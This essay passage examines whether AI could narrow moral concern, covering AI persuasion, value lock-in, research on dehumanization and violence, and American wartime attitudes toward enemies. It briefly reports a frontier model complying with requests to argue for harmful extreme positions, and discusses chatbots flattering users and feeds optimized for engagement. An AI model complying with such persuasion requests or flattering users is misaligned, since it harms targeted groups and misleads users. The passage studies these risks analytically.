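A government or political movement could also use AI to narrow concern deliberately, for instance by having a model argue against a minority in millions of private conversations. This would require a model that complies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models would argue for harmful positions, including on radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused on extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without being tricked. Refusals give limited protection, since a government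 can retrain a model whose weights are public or build its own.

The last way AI could narrow moral concern is through the values that companies build into widely used models. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *AI character is a big deal*, compare AI companies to an employer who picks the future workforce for all of humanity. They define a model's character as the stable dispositions that affect how it handles ethically significant situations, and expect it to influence users' ethical views both directly and through other people who use AI. A company could give a model narrow values on purpose, or by neglect if nobody there thought about how the model discusses farm animals or foreigners.

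A model with narrow values doesn't necessarily narrow people's concern. If it gives chickens the same weight as the average user does, it might make vegetarians care less and other people care more, leaving the average unchanged. It could still make concern less likely to widen later. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back to users, and then learn from what those users write. In records of real GPT use, diversity dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the proposed loop, but lower diversity doesn't necessarily mean narrower concern, since people can also converge on wide concern.

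### Five premises

The side-effect route depends on the most assumptions, so it is worth writing them out.

1. People's moral concern can contract.
2. Content that narrows concern wins more attention or approval than content that doesn't.
3. AI systems trained to win attention or approval learn to promote or produce this content.
4. Exposure to it changes what people value, and not only what they say.
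5. These changes add up faster than other influences undo them.

If all five are true, moral concern will contract in populations that use such systems. The argument fails if any of them is false.

People do not always approve of what holds their attention. Someone may spend an hour on furious posts about immigrants and later call the hour a waste. A feed trained to maximize time spent would then favor content that narrows moral concern, while a chatbot trained on user ratings might not. Chatbots that flatter their users would not necessarily lower the average level of concern either, because they would agree with people who have wide concern as readily as with people who have narrow concern. The average would fall only if narrow views were more common among the people the chatbot flatters, or if flattery shifted people with narrow views more than people with wide views.

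Deliberately using AI to narrow moral concern requires that concern can contract, that the messages change what people value, and that the effect builds up. The messages don't have to be popular, and no system has to learn to favor them, because a government can pay for messages that nobody enjoys and require people to see them. For a model's built-in values to narrow concern, the same three conditions must hold, and the model's concern must also be narrower than its users'.

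### Objections to each premise

Few people deny outright that moral concern can contract. Singer allows that it can, but predicts that the arguments for wide concern will survive and bring it back, so his view counts against the claim that such changes accumulate. A more direct objection is that only factual beliefs have changed, as in Lewis's mousetrap example. If a feed convinces people that most asylum seekers are criminals, they may treat asylum seekers worse without any change in their values. Evidence from wars, shortages and propaganda campaigns bears on this objection, especially if it shows whether concern returned once people learned the truth.

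A common objection is that audiences choose what they already like. People who dislike foreigners click on hostile stories, so a link between reading such stories and disliking foreigners may only reflect who reads them. This is an objection to the claim that exposure changes values, but it supports the claim that content that encourages narrower concern wins attention, because it depends on such content already having an audience. Researchers could separate choice from influence by randomly assigning people to different feeds or chatbots and measuring their moral concern weeks later.

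The objection is probably weaker for chatbots. MacAskill and Davidson describe a person who asks an AI how to vote but has only weak views on the candidates and on how to reason about the choice. That person would be content with many different answers, so the answer they get doesn't simply reflect what they wanted to hear. People may still resist the AI's answer, as Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) indicate in the title of their paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

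Critics also argue that media have only small effects on what people think. Small effects can still add up, depending on how quickly they fade. Suppose a feed lowers people's average rating of outgroup members by 0.01 points a month on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which is too little for most surveys to detect. If other influences undo 5 percent of the accumulated drop each month, the drop will level off at 0.20 points, more than a third of the current gap between the ratings of ingroup and outgroup members. If they undo half of it each month, it will never exceed 0.02 points. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring people once, right after they read something. They would have to continue the exposure for months and keep measuring people after it stopped.

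Rival persuaders may cancel each other out, as advertisements for two candidates often do. If so, moral concern could stay the same even though each message is persuasive on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran three large experiments in which people discussed an issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. Such experiments can measure how much one persuader moves someone, but not what happens when another argues the opposite the next day. A better test would expose the same people to both sides.

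There are two reasons to doubt that rival persuaders will cancel each other out and so protect outsiders. First, many outsiders have no persuader on their side, since foreigners can't vote, and chickens can't vote or post online. Second, rivals cancel out only if they push in different directions. MacAskill and Davidson expect that only a handful of companies will lead in powerful AI and that they may copy whatever seems to work for the others. If every company optimizes for the time people spend on its product, and hostility increases that time, competition will make the problem worse.

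Another objection is that companies train their models toward inclusive values, and this training could outweigh any tendency to produce hostile content to win approval. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. This is an objection to the claim about what systems learn, and it is stronger for chatbots than for feeds, which mostly rank what other people have written. The documents only describe what the companies intend, so researchers would have to test the models themselves in long conversations with users who express hostility.

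Even if companies train models well, competition may undo it. MacAskill and Davidson consider the argument that competition will push companies toward models that flatter users or take on whatever character they want, and that users will get around any values they dislike. They reply that companies with very different cultures succeed, and that some improvements put a company at almost no competitive disadvantage. For example, a user who is mildly annoyed when a chatbot encourages them to reflect on their values probably won't switch to another one. They also think that early choices affect what the public expects. Whether people are horrified by a chatbot without ethical commitments might depend on whether they are used to chatbots that have them or to obedient tools.

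Well-behaved AI could also make selfishness more common. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people can adopt an AI that prevents them from acting selfishly. Because the restriction makes their promises credible, people who cooperate only when others do start to cooperate. But it also gives a material advantage to people with selfish preferences, so those preferences spread, the share of cooperators falls, and eventually nobody adopts the AI. If people can refuse to deal with each other, cooperation can last without this effect, although it isn't guaranteed. The model covers only cooperation between people who interact, so it has little bearing on concern for distant beings, and it contains no data on real people. Still, it shows that an AI can behave inclusively without making its users more inclusive.

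Finally, AI can widen concern. If conversation with a chatbot can change what people value, it can presumably do so in either direction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers instructed a chatbot to make lenient moral judgments harsher and harsh ones more lenient. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers aim to widen concern. It calls for AI that mediates between conflicting interests without favoring the privileged over the vulnerable, and eventually for an ethical framework that includes animals and digital minds.

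This objection is strongest against the claim that narrowing accumulates faster than other influences reverse it, since widely used AI could be one of those influences. But although AI can widen concern, whether it widens concern more than it narrows it depends on how systems behave in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to do either.

### How a temporary contraction could have lasting effects

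Even if AI narrowed moral concern, that concern might recover after a decade or two. The contraction would still harm the people who lived through it, but some philosophers also worry that decisions made during it could outlast it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses the term *value lock-in* for the point at which the values that govern the world stop changing.

MacAskill develops the idea in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay is about events that could easily have gone differently, whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. MacAskill thinks morality has kept changing so far partly because people die, can't determine their successors' values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out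 their wishes after death. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might remove those limits.

In MacAskill's main example, a dominant government wants a constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and gives it control over military and police systems. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Later AGIs will learn and change, so the government periodically reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. If the government wrote the constitution during a contraction of moral concern and gave noncitizens no legal standing, they would remain excluded even after citizens began to care about them again.

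Lock-in could also start with a temporary hold on power. Rulers who can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The critical decisions could therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

Training could also make values persist. MacAskill points out that most future minds may be AI systems whose preferences people choose. Moral progress may have depended on each generation forming its views partly afresh, and designers could end this by giving new minds the moral norms of their time. A milder version could happen with current methods if a company trained a model on ratings collected while people were unusually hostile to outsiders. Because AI systems help to build their successors, the model could pass that hostility on to the next one.

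### Doubts about lock-in

Reviewing MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software also changes, even though anyone can copy it forever. Hanson adds that immortality doesn't give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could compete with each other. He thinks lasting control would require one AI to become more capable than everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

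MacAskill's later essay contains partial answers. Checking new systems against a stored original is meant to prevent the drift Hanson describes, and separate countries could each lock in their own values, or bind each other by treaties that AI enforces, without any one country ruling the world. But a stored original helps only if whoever controls it wants to keep using it. Hanson's examples suggest they may not, because founders often lose control of their institutions to people with different aims.

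A contraction of moral concern doesn't have to be permanent to be worrying. A law that denied a group protection for a century after most people had come to regret it would do serious harm, and ordinary institutions that are hard to amend could keep it in place. Hanson's doubts are therefore a strong objection to claims about the next million years, but a much weaker one to claims about the next hundred.

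Some critics question the aim of locking in good values. A review in Prospect points out that people tend to believe their own moral views are right, and that history shows they are often mistaken, most obviously in the case of the slave trade. MacAskill largely agrees. His book recommends a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this is paradoxical, because some institutions would have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

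Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to protect such a debate, or to limit competition between countries, could itself stop values from changing. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) argues that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without consent or authority from anyone living or yet to be born. It adds that keeping a variety of values available is not the same as accepting that people disagree deeply about morality.

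In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. An AI need not narrow its concern out of fear, as Buchanan and Powell think people do. But it might follow an argument to a conclusion that few people would accept, for example that insects' interests outweigh humanity's.

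If locking in any present moral view is a mistake, the long-term argument against contraction is an argument for keeping moral views open to correction, whether their concern is wide or narrow. Someone who thinks people now care far too little about chickens should not want today's values made permanent, even if AI never narrows them.

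## Whether seeing people as less than human leads to harming them

The argument that AI could narrow moral concern assumes that concern can contract. People often cite *dehumanization* to explain how a society came to accept an atrocity. The term means regarding or describing people as less than fully human, or as lacking human mental capacities. In 1994, Hutus in Rwanda murdered close to a million Tutsis, whom propagandists had often compared to snakes. Twenty years later Adama Dieng, then the UN's special adviser on preventing genocide, said the genocide had started with dehumanization, not with the killings.

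If Dieng is right, it is an early warning of violence when people start to see a group as less human. Critics reply that calling people animals is a way of insulting them, and that killers usually know their victims are human and hate them for human reasons. In that case, anyone who watched only for talk of vermin would miss much of the danger.

### What people deny when they dehumanize

Researchers disagree about which human qualities people deny to those they dehumanize. The psychologist Harriet Over rejects most of their theories but summarizes them in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019). One of the most influential comes from Nick Haslam and colleagues, who asked people to rate which traits set humans apart from other species and which are characteristic of humans. People rated civility, refinement, rationality and maturity as setting humans apart. Haslam calls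 the denial of these traits *animalistic* dehumanization, as when a colonist regards a conquered people as savages. They rated warmth, openness and emotional depth as characteristic of humans. Denying those traits is *mechanistic* dehumanization, as when an employer sees workers as interchangeable machines. A related theory concerns emotions such as pride, guilt and remorse, which people tend to attribute more to their own group than to others.

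Other researchers focus on how people judge minds on two dimensions, *agency* (the capacity to think and act intentionally) and *experience* (the capacity to feel sensations and emotions). Moral concern weakens more when people deny a being's experience than when they deny its agency. Crimston and colleagues cite evidence that people are less willing to defend a mistreated being if someone has portrayed it as lacking emotion, warmth or higher thought.

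Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced a much blunter measure in 2015. Participants see the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which five silhouettes progress from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and rate how evolved a group is on a slider from 0 to 100. American participants in the original research rated Americans and Europeans a little above 90 on average, and Arabs and Muslims about 10 to 14 points lower. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) labels the ends of the slider "not at all human" and "fully human" and reverses the scores, so a group rated 80 has a dehumanization score of 20.

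Very different attitudes can produce the same average. If people rate one group 91 on average and another 80, nearly everyone may have rated the second group a little lower, or about one person in eight may have rated it 0 while the rest rated both groups the same. The second possibility seems more dangerous.

The measures can also give different results. A slaveholder might rate enslaved people low on the picture scale while knowing that they feel pain. A hurried doctor might forget that a patient has feelings but still rate the patient at 100. Researchers call both attitudes dehumanization, which causes some of their disagreement about whether dehumanization leads to violence.

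### Overheard insults and electric shocks

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known account of how dehumanization could lead to harm. He argues that most people condemn themselves when they break their moral standards, but that they can switch this self-condemnation off. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) lists several ways to do so: people can call the harm honorable, describe it in sanitized language, shift responsibility to others, play down the damage, or blame and dehumanize the victims. On this account, dehumanization removes a restraint on violence but doesn't supply a motive for it.

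In 1975, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested whether people punish others more harshly after hearing them described as less than human. They put 72 male college students into teams of three and asked them to supervise another group, which was supposedly making decisions in a nearby room. When the group decided badly, the students punished it with an electric shock, choosing a level from 1 to 10. The shocks were fake, but the students didn't know that. Beforehand, some students overheard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, others overheard it described as an animalistic, rotten bunch, and the rest heard no description. The students gave the strongest shocks to the "animalistic" group and the weakest to the praised one. They also gave stronger shocks when the team shared responsibility for the level, but the description had a larger effect.

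However, calling people rotten also implies that they are bad, and students may punish bad people harder whether or not they think of them as animals. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues point out that Bandura's team didn't account for dislike, which the label presumably increased too. A better test would have added an equally harsh insult that fits only humans, such as "a crooked, spiteful bunch".

Few researchers have run comparable experiments, partly because they hesitate to make volunteers despise a group, and those who followed up the idea changed the procedure. In one set of studies, people who read animal slurs about an invented political group became more willing to endorse harming it, much as Bandura would predict. But they thought the group had as many uniquely human qualities as other participants did. The slurs increased support for harm by making the group seem undesirable, which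 counts against Bandura's explanation.

In Webber (2014), participants killed more insects in an extermination task, and felt less guilty, when the insects seemed less like humans. But a humanlike insect is probably also more likable, so these studies have a similar problem. Degrading descriptions have made people harsher in varied settings, but it is much less certain that they do so by making the target seem less human.

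### Words for minds in Nazi propaganda

Experiments can't reproduce the years before a genocide, so Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, studied what Nazi propagandists wrote about Jews between November 1927 and April 1945. They reasoned that if denying people's capacity to think and feel makes it easier to kill them, words for mental states should have become rarer in the propaganda before the mass killing began. They date its start to July 1941, when German forces in Belarus and Lithuania went from more limited shootings to murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately.

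The texts came from an online archive of propaganda in English translation. One of the researchers, who didn't yet know what the study was testing, extracted the passages about Jews, including indirect references such as "international finance" where the context supported that reading. The passages totaled 57,011 words from 140 items. A program counted how many of those words were on a list of 326 mental-state terms, divided into agency (such as "plan" and "think") and experience (such as "hurt" and "enjoy"). The researchers grouped the passages by month, dropped months with fewer than 100 words, and estimated the trends before and after July 1941.

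Before the mass killing, experience words fell by about 0.004 per hundred words a month, or 0.6 or 0.7 per hundred over almost fourteen years. Agency words showed no clear trend. When the killing began, agency words jumped by 0.47 per hundred, while experience words did not change significantly. Terms such as "plans" and "evil" became more common, and "love" and "benevolent" became rarer. Landry, Orr and Mere suggest that propagandists had begun to portray Jews as demons, capable of clever planning but subhuman in moral character. They speculate that this portrayal gave an excuse to executioners who were sickened by shooting civilians.

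The researchers also counted these words in passages of the same propaganda that weren't about Jews. Experience words became more common there before July 1941, so their decline in the passages about Jews wasn't part of a general change in style. The jump in agency words is weaker evidence, because it was almost as large in the other passages, at 0.45. Only the later trends differed. Agency words began to fall in the other passages but may have kept rising in the passages about Jews, where the change in trend fell just short of statistical significance.

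The record also has large gaps. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text, and 81 percent of the months before July 1941 were missing, compared with 44 percent of the later ones. Counting words also can't show whose pain a sentence about Jews refers to. Landry, Orr and Mere call their results suggestive, which seems right. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether readers or killers believed what propagandists wrote.

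### Traitors, thieves and other human enemies

Over draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of material. In *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Nazi propaganda also called Jews criminals and traitors. Such accusations make sense only against humans. Over therefore thinks that the writers recognized their targets as human, at least implicitly, and used animal names because they convey several insults at once. "Louse" conveys that a group is threatening, contaminating, low in status and all alike, while "enemy" conveys only the threat. People also compare themselves to animals with pride, as American revolutionaries did when they put a rattlesnake on a flag.

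Over also objects that Haslam's lists consist mostly of pleasant traits. If Haslam had asked how humans differ from angels, people might have named greed, laziness and spite. Someone who thinks that foreigners lack warmth and civility may therefore just dislike them rather than see them as less human. Over proposes a test in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2020). People who see a group as less human should credit it with less of every human trait, including spite and jealousy, whereas people who merely dislike it should credit it with more spite and less warmth. After seven experiments along these lines, Over and coworkers concluded that people see outgroups as equally human but nastier. Jeroen Vaes disputes this in *Dehumanization after all* (2023), arguing that researchers can separate the denial of human traits from a preference for one's own group.

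The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom argue that cruel people know their victims have human feelings and choose their methods accordingly. Torturers humiliate their victims and force them to watch each other suffer, and regimes kill some people in public as a warning to the rest. It would make no sense to do these things to rats. People who call someone a rat to their face also assume that the person will understand the insult and mind it.

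Defenders of the theory say these critics misrepresent it. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, call the critics' version an "unrecognizable straw man". Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, say Over mainly attacks an exaggerated version of the claims, though they welcome some of Over's suggestions for research. Most psychologists think people deny others' humanity by degrees. A committed Nazi could accept that Jews were biologically human and still believe they lacked the moral qualities of a true human being. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks people who dehumanize a group see it as human and subhuman at once, which makes it seem monstrous. Smith's idea could explain why killers both torment their victims and call them vermin, but Over asks what evidence could count against it.

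Cruelty is strong evidence that torturers don't see their victims as mindless, but weak evidence that they don't see them as a lower kind of human, since people can humiliate those they consider inferior. Over also notes that families cherish babies and pets without thinking they have refinement or reason, and that people harm groups for faults considered human, such as disloyalty. Seeing someone as less than human is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harming them. It could still be a cause of harm, just as smoking causes many cases of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it.

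### Harm for gain and harm that seems deserved

Dehumanization may increase only some kinds of violence. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish harm that people do to get something else from harm that they think the victim deserves. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper wants the money and would have been content to get it without shooting. Someone who wants a murderer executed wants the murderer to suffer and understand why, which the murderer could not do without a mind. Rai and colleagues therefore predicted that seeing people as lacking minds would increase only violence used to get something else.

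They asked some participants how much they approved of sweatshop labor and animal experiments, and others how much they approved of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. All participants then rated the victims' capacities to plan, suffer, love and hate. A second study asked about drone strikes, described as killing either Iraqi civilians as collateral damage or members of the terrorist group ISIS. In a third, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was a 29-year-old named John who was ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure. Others read only that he was a man.

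| Result | Harm for gain | Harm seen as deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between victims' perceived humanity and approval of the practices | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| The same correlation for drone strikes | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to break the thumb of "John" | 3.90 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to break the thumb of "a man" | 4.64 | 4.04 |

The results fit the prediction, but the thumb experiment is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two kinds of harm was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). Participants may also have spared John because his name, age and worries made them feel they knew him, rather than because he seemed more human. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication of the work, from 2024.

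Rai and colleagues also tested whether harming someone leads people to see him as less human. Participants who imagined harming a stranger for money then rated his humanity at 3.91, while those who imagined no harm rated it at 4.46. Imagining a deserved punishment had no such effect. When a stranger seemed to have few human capacities, participants who imagined punishing him for immoral behavior credited him with more of them. People apparently adjust their view of a victim's mind to suit what they want to do. The experiment on animals used for food had a similar result.

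This distinction matters for the coastal country that rescues refugees from the sea. If its citizens want to save money on patrols, it helps them to think that refugees feel loss less deeply than other people do. If citizens come to see refugees as invaders, they can wish them harm while still believing that refugees are intelligent, feel fear and love their children. Moral concern contracts in both cases, but a survey about refugees' minds would detect only the first change.

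Other evidence suggests that people also dehumanize those they want to punish. In three studies, *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013) found that people who felt more anger, disgust and contempt toward offenders also saw them as less human, with correlations between .21 and .37. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* (2025) reports that the more harmful people considered an act, the less evolved they rated the person who did it. The first result may be open to Over's objection about pleasant traits, because saying that a criminal isn't "refined and cultured" can just be criticism. *Attribution of undesirable character traits rather than trait-based dehumanization predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) used six preregistered studies to separate criticism from dehumanization, and found that how bad people thought the criminals were predicted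 punishment, while the human traits they denied them did not.

### Whether it is more than dislike

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate dehumanization from dislike. They counted only explicit denials of humanity, such as low ratings on the "Ascent of Man" picture, and combined 120 existing studies that had 128,022 participants in total. Support for violence correlated more strongly with dehumanization (.35) than with dislike (.16). When they used both to predict support for violence, the association fell to .30 for dehumanization and almost to zero (.04) for dislike.

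That comparison understated the link between dislike and support for violence, because 63 percent of its results for dislike came from general measures, such as how cold people felt toward a group. Measures of hatred, anger and prejudice were much more strongly linked to support for violence. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,773 people in seven new samples, including people on both sides of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and also asked about contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, and how immoral and stupid the other group seemed. Dehumanization still predicted support for killing or war crimes in every sample, with standardized effects between .14 and .40.

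They then asked people who had rated a group at 70 or lower what they meant. About 59 percent of these 1,180 people chose the literal answer, that "in some sense" they believed the group was truly less than human. The rest said they had been expressing some other attitude. Those who answered literally supported violence more than others who had given similar ratings and felt similar dislike, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. The words "in some sense" make the literal answer easy to choose, since someone could pick it and mean only that the group behaves monstrously. Still, the survey makes it hard to argue that the language is always a figure of speech.

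Finally, they ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Some read an article and watched videos about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or felt guilty about invading Ukraine, and the others saw nothing. The material reduced dehumanization of Russian soldiers (d = 0.48) and support for war crimes against them (d = 0.40). In a statistical analysis, the fall in dehumanization accounted for more of the fall in support than any measure of dislike did.

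This is the best evidence that dehumanization affects support for violence, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The material also told people that some soldiers had refused to attack and regretted what they had done, and such soldiers deserve less punishment. Reading it reduced every form of dislike, too. The researchers measured everything in one session, so they can't rule out that people first softened toward the soldiers and then rated them as more human to match. They measured approval of violence rather than violent acts, and many people who approve of a war crime would never commit one.

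The results contradict those of Rai and colleagues less than they seem to. Rai and colleagues measured whether people think victims can plan, suffer and love. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues asked respondents whether victims are fully human, which people may understand as a question about moral worth. Someone can believe that an enemy soldier plans cleverly, suffers intensely and is still a lower form of life, much like the demon that Nazi propagandists may have portrayed after July 1941. A person who sees a victim this way can believe both that the victim would suffer from punishment and that the punishment is righteous.

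### Cause, excuse and warning sign

Dehumanization is probably a modest cause of harm and also a way of excusing it. The evidence that it causes harm is strongest for exploitation and neglect, where people gain by ignoring the victim's feelings. In hatred and revenge, people who openly regard a group as less than human are more likely to support violence against it, but researchers haven't yet shown how much this view contributes beyond the belief that the group is dangerous and wicked. The evidence that dehumanization serves as an excuse comes mainly from studies in which people imagined harming someone for money or learned that an animal would become food. The two roles can also reinforce each other. A factory owner who underpays workers may decide that they don't feel hardship as others do, and then find it easier to cut their pay again.

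Dehumanization misses some cases of contraction and also raises false alarms. People give terrorists some of the lowest ratings on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, yet don't doubt that terrorists can think and feel. Concern for a group could fall just as far if its neighbors came to see it as traitors, without anyone comparing it to insects. A low rating on the "Ascent of Man" picture can be a false alarm. People may have seen the group that way for decades, in which case their concern hasn't contracted, or the rating may reflect only a mistaken factual belief.

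Mass killing is also rare, so even a warning sign that precedes most mass killings can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose dehumanizing language increases in 40 countries over ten years, and mass killing follows in two of them but also begins in one country where the language didn't change. The increase would have preceded two of the three mass killings, but 38 of the 40 alarms would have been false. Such an increase could still justify a closer look, such as checking whether leaders are also accusing the group of plotting or whether armed men are organizing, but not the conclusion that a massacre is coming.

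The propaganda study's most useful comparison was between passages about Jews and other passages from the same sources, because words for feelings became rarer only in the passages about Jews. People monitoring such language should likewise check whether descriptions of one group are changing relative to descriptions of others, and track accusations of treachery and conspiracy along with animal names. Predicting when violence will start would still be difficult. Words for feelings declined too gradually for anyone to have used them to predict the killing in the summer of 1941, and agency words jumped only after the killing had begun.

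The disagreement also affects what to do after an alarm. If people harm a group because they overlook its feelings, stories about its members' lives should help. Over warns that drawing attention to a group's thoughts could backfire if people already believe the group is scheming against them. The article about Russian soldiers didn't backfire, but it described remorse and disobedience, which contradicted the belief that the soldiers were wicked. An article about how cleverly the soldiers planned their attacks would also have shown that they had human minds, but it might well have increased support for killing them.

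## How war changes concern for enemies and for one's own side

In the 1940s, pollsters tracked American opinion of the Japanese through the whole war and into the peace, which has seldom been done for a wartime enemy. The polling organization NORC compiled its own and others' surveys in a report published in August 1946, a year after Japan surrendered.

In May 1942, five months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, 28 percent of Americans said they personally hated the Japanese people, and 18 percent said they hated the German people. In February 1944, NORC asked Americans how they would treat the people of Japan after the war. Some gave more than one answer. Forty percent recommended kind treatment or re-education, 49 percent strict supervision, and 20 percent severe measures. About half of those who recommended severe measures meant killing the whole population.

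In November 1944, Gallup asked what to do with Japan "as a country" and got harsher answers than an earlier poll had. Thirteen percent favored killing every Japanese person left alive, and another 33 percent favored breaking Japan up or ending its existence as a state. Part of the difference probably came from the wording, since NORC noticed that people recommended harsher treatment for "Japan" than for "the Japanese people". Reports of new atrocities had also come out between the two polls.

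These polls can't show how far concern for the Japanese had fallen, because nobody had asked comparable questions before the war. Hostility also predated the war, and Congress had barred almost all Japanese immigration in 1924. Polls about the Germans give a better idea of how quickly opinion changed. In June 1943, 22 percent of Americans thought the German people would always want war. By July 1945, after Allied troops had reached the concentration camps, 41 percent of those with an opinion thought so.

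Thinking that a nation will always want war is a factual belief, and people could give it up without changing their values. The wish to kill all Japanese people is harder to explain that way, because babies in Japan were no danger to anyone, whatever Americans believed about their parents. Some of the 13 percent who expressed this wish may only have been venting anger at an interviewer, but the rest had apparently lost all moral concern for these children.

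### What the men who fought the Japanese wanted

In an Army survey that NORC reprints, infantry veterans in the Pacific were less likely to want the whole Japanese nation wiped out after the war than veterans in Europe, who had never fought the Japanese. This suggests that danger is not enough to produce hatred. Among the Pacific veterans, 42 percent wanted to wipe out the nation and 47 percent wanted to punish the leaders but not ordinary people. Among the veterans in Europe, a majority wanted to wipe out the nation and 29 percent wanted to punish only the leaders. The two groups gave similar answers about Germany, where about two-thirds of each wanted to punish only the leaders.

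In *The Function in Combat of Attitudes toward War with Specific Nations*, the political scientist David Truman (1951) reviewed the U.S. Army's wartime research and concluded that soldiers had mostly acquired their hatred of the enemy in civilian life. Combat did not generally increase it and may have reduced it. Truman suggested that hatred of the Japanese was fragile because it had little basis in experience. The Army's "Why We Fight" films taught recruits facts about the war but had little or no effect on how much they hated the enemy.

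Contact with the enemy didn't always soften soldiers. Men who said they had witnessed atrocities in the Pacific hated the Japanese more than other men there did, and many who had seen Japanese prisoners said that seeing them made them feel more like killing. The Army compared different men in different places rather than following the same men over time, so some differences could have existed before the men were sent there, though the Army had no obvious reason to send its more forgiving recruits to the Pacific.

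These infantrymen generally said that prayer and the wish not to let the other men down helped them more than hatred did when the fighting was hard. They could be intensely loyal to their own side without hating the enemy as intensely.

### How air forces came to bomb cities

The rules about whom a country may kill can change faster than its people's feelings. On September 1, 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month anyway, but for the first eight months of the war British planes mostly dropped leaflets on German cities.

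Britain began bombing industrial targets in Germany in May 1940, after a German raid had burned the center of Rotterdam. By the following May, German raids on British cities had killed more than 40,000 civilians. British bombers flew at night because too many were shot down by day, but in the dark they rarely found their targets. A 1941 study of aerial photographs found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942, the government told its bomber crews to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, which in practice meant bombing the districts where they lived.

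American commanders in Europe preferred to aim at factories and railways, though their bombs often missed. They gave up that preference in Japan. In March 1945, American planes firebombed Tokyo, killing around 100,000 people in one night. In August, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) puts the deaths there at between roughly 100,000 and more than 200,000.

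Someone could support every one of these steps without caring less about enemy civilians. An attack is a *military necessity* if it serves an important war aim and no less harmful attack would do. A British minister in 1942 might have valued German lives as much as he did in 1939 but concluded that bombing cities was the only way to hit back, and that losing to Hitler would be worse. If this was the reason, city bombing should have declined once better methods became available. By 1944, British crews could hit much smaller targets, and Germany was losing. But they kept bombing cities, and in February 1945 they and the Americans killed about 25,000 people in Dresden. Some commanders sincerely believed that such raids would shorten the war. But they now accepted weaker evidence of necessity than they would have demanded in 1939, which is a contraction of concern even if nobody hated the victims.

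Scruples about killing enemy civilians persisted. In the Korean War, American bombing destroyed most of the North's cities, but American leaders kept insisting they were attacking military targets. They would have had little reason to say so if the public had stopped caring about civilians. Governments also tightened the law. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protected civilians under enemy control, and a 1977 protocol banned targeting civilians and bombing a whole city as though it were a single target. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. *A Theory of Moral Psychology and International Norms* notes that civilians now have more legal protection than ever before, though it is imperfect.

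### Twenty thousand soldiers or two million foreigners

Governments can write a rule into law without convincing the public. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether Americans would now reject an attack like the one on Hiroshima by describing an imaginary war in which the United States could either invade Iran or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. According to CISAC's summary of a talk by Sagan, also titled *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 60 percent approved of an atomic attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to avoid an assault on Tehran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The same share approved when the attack would kill 2 million.

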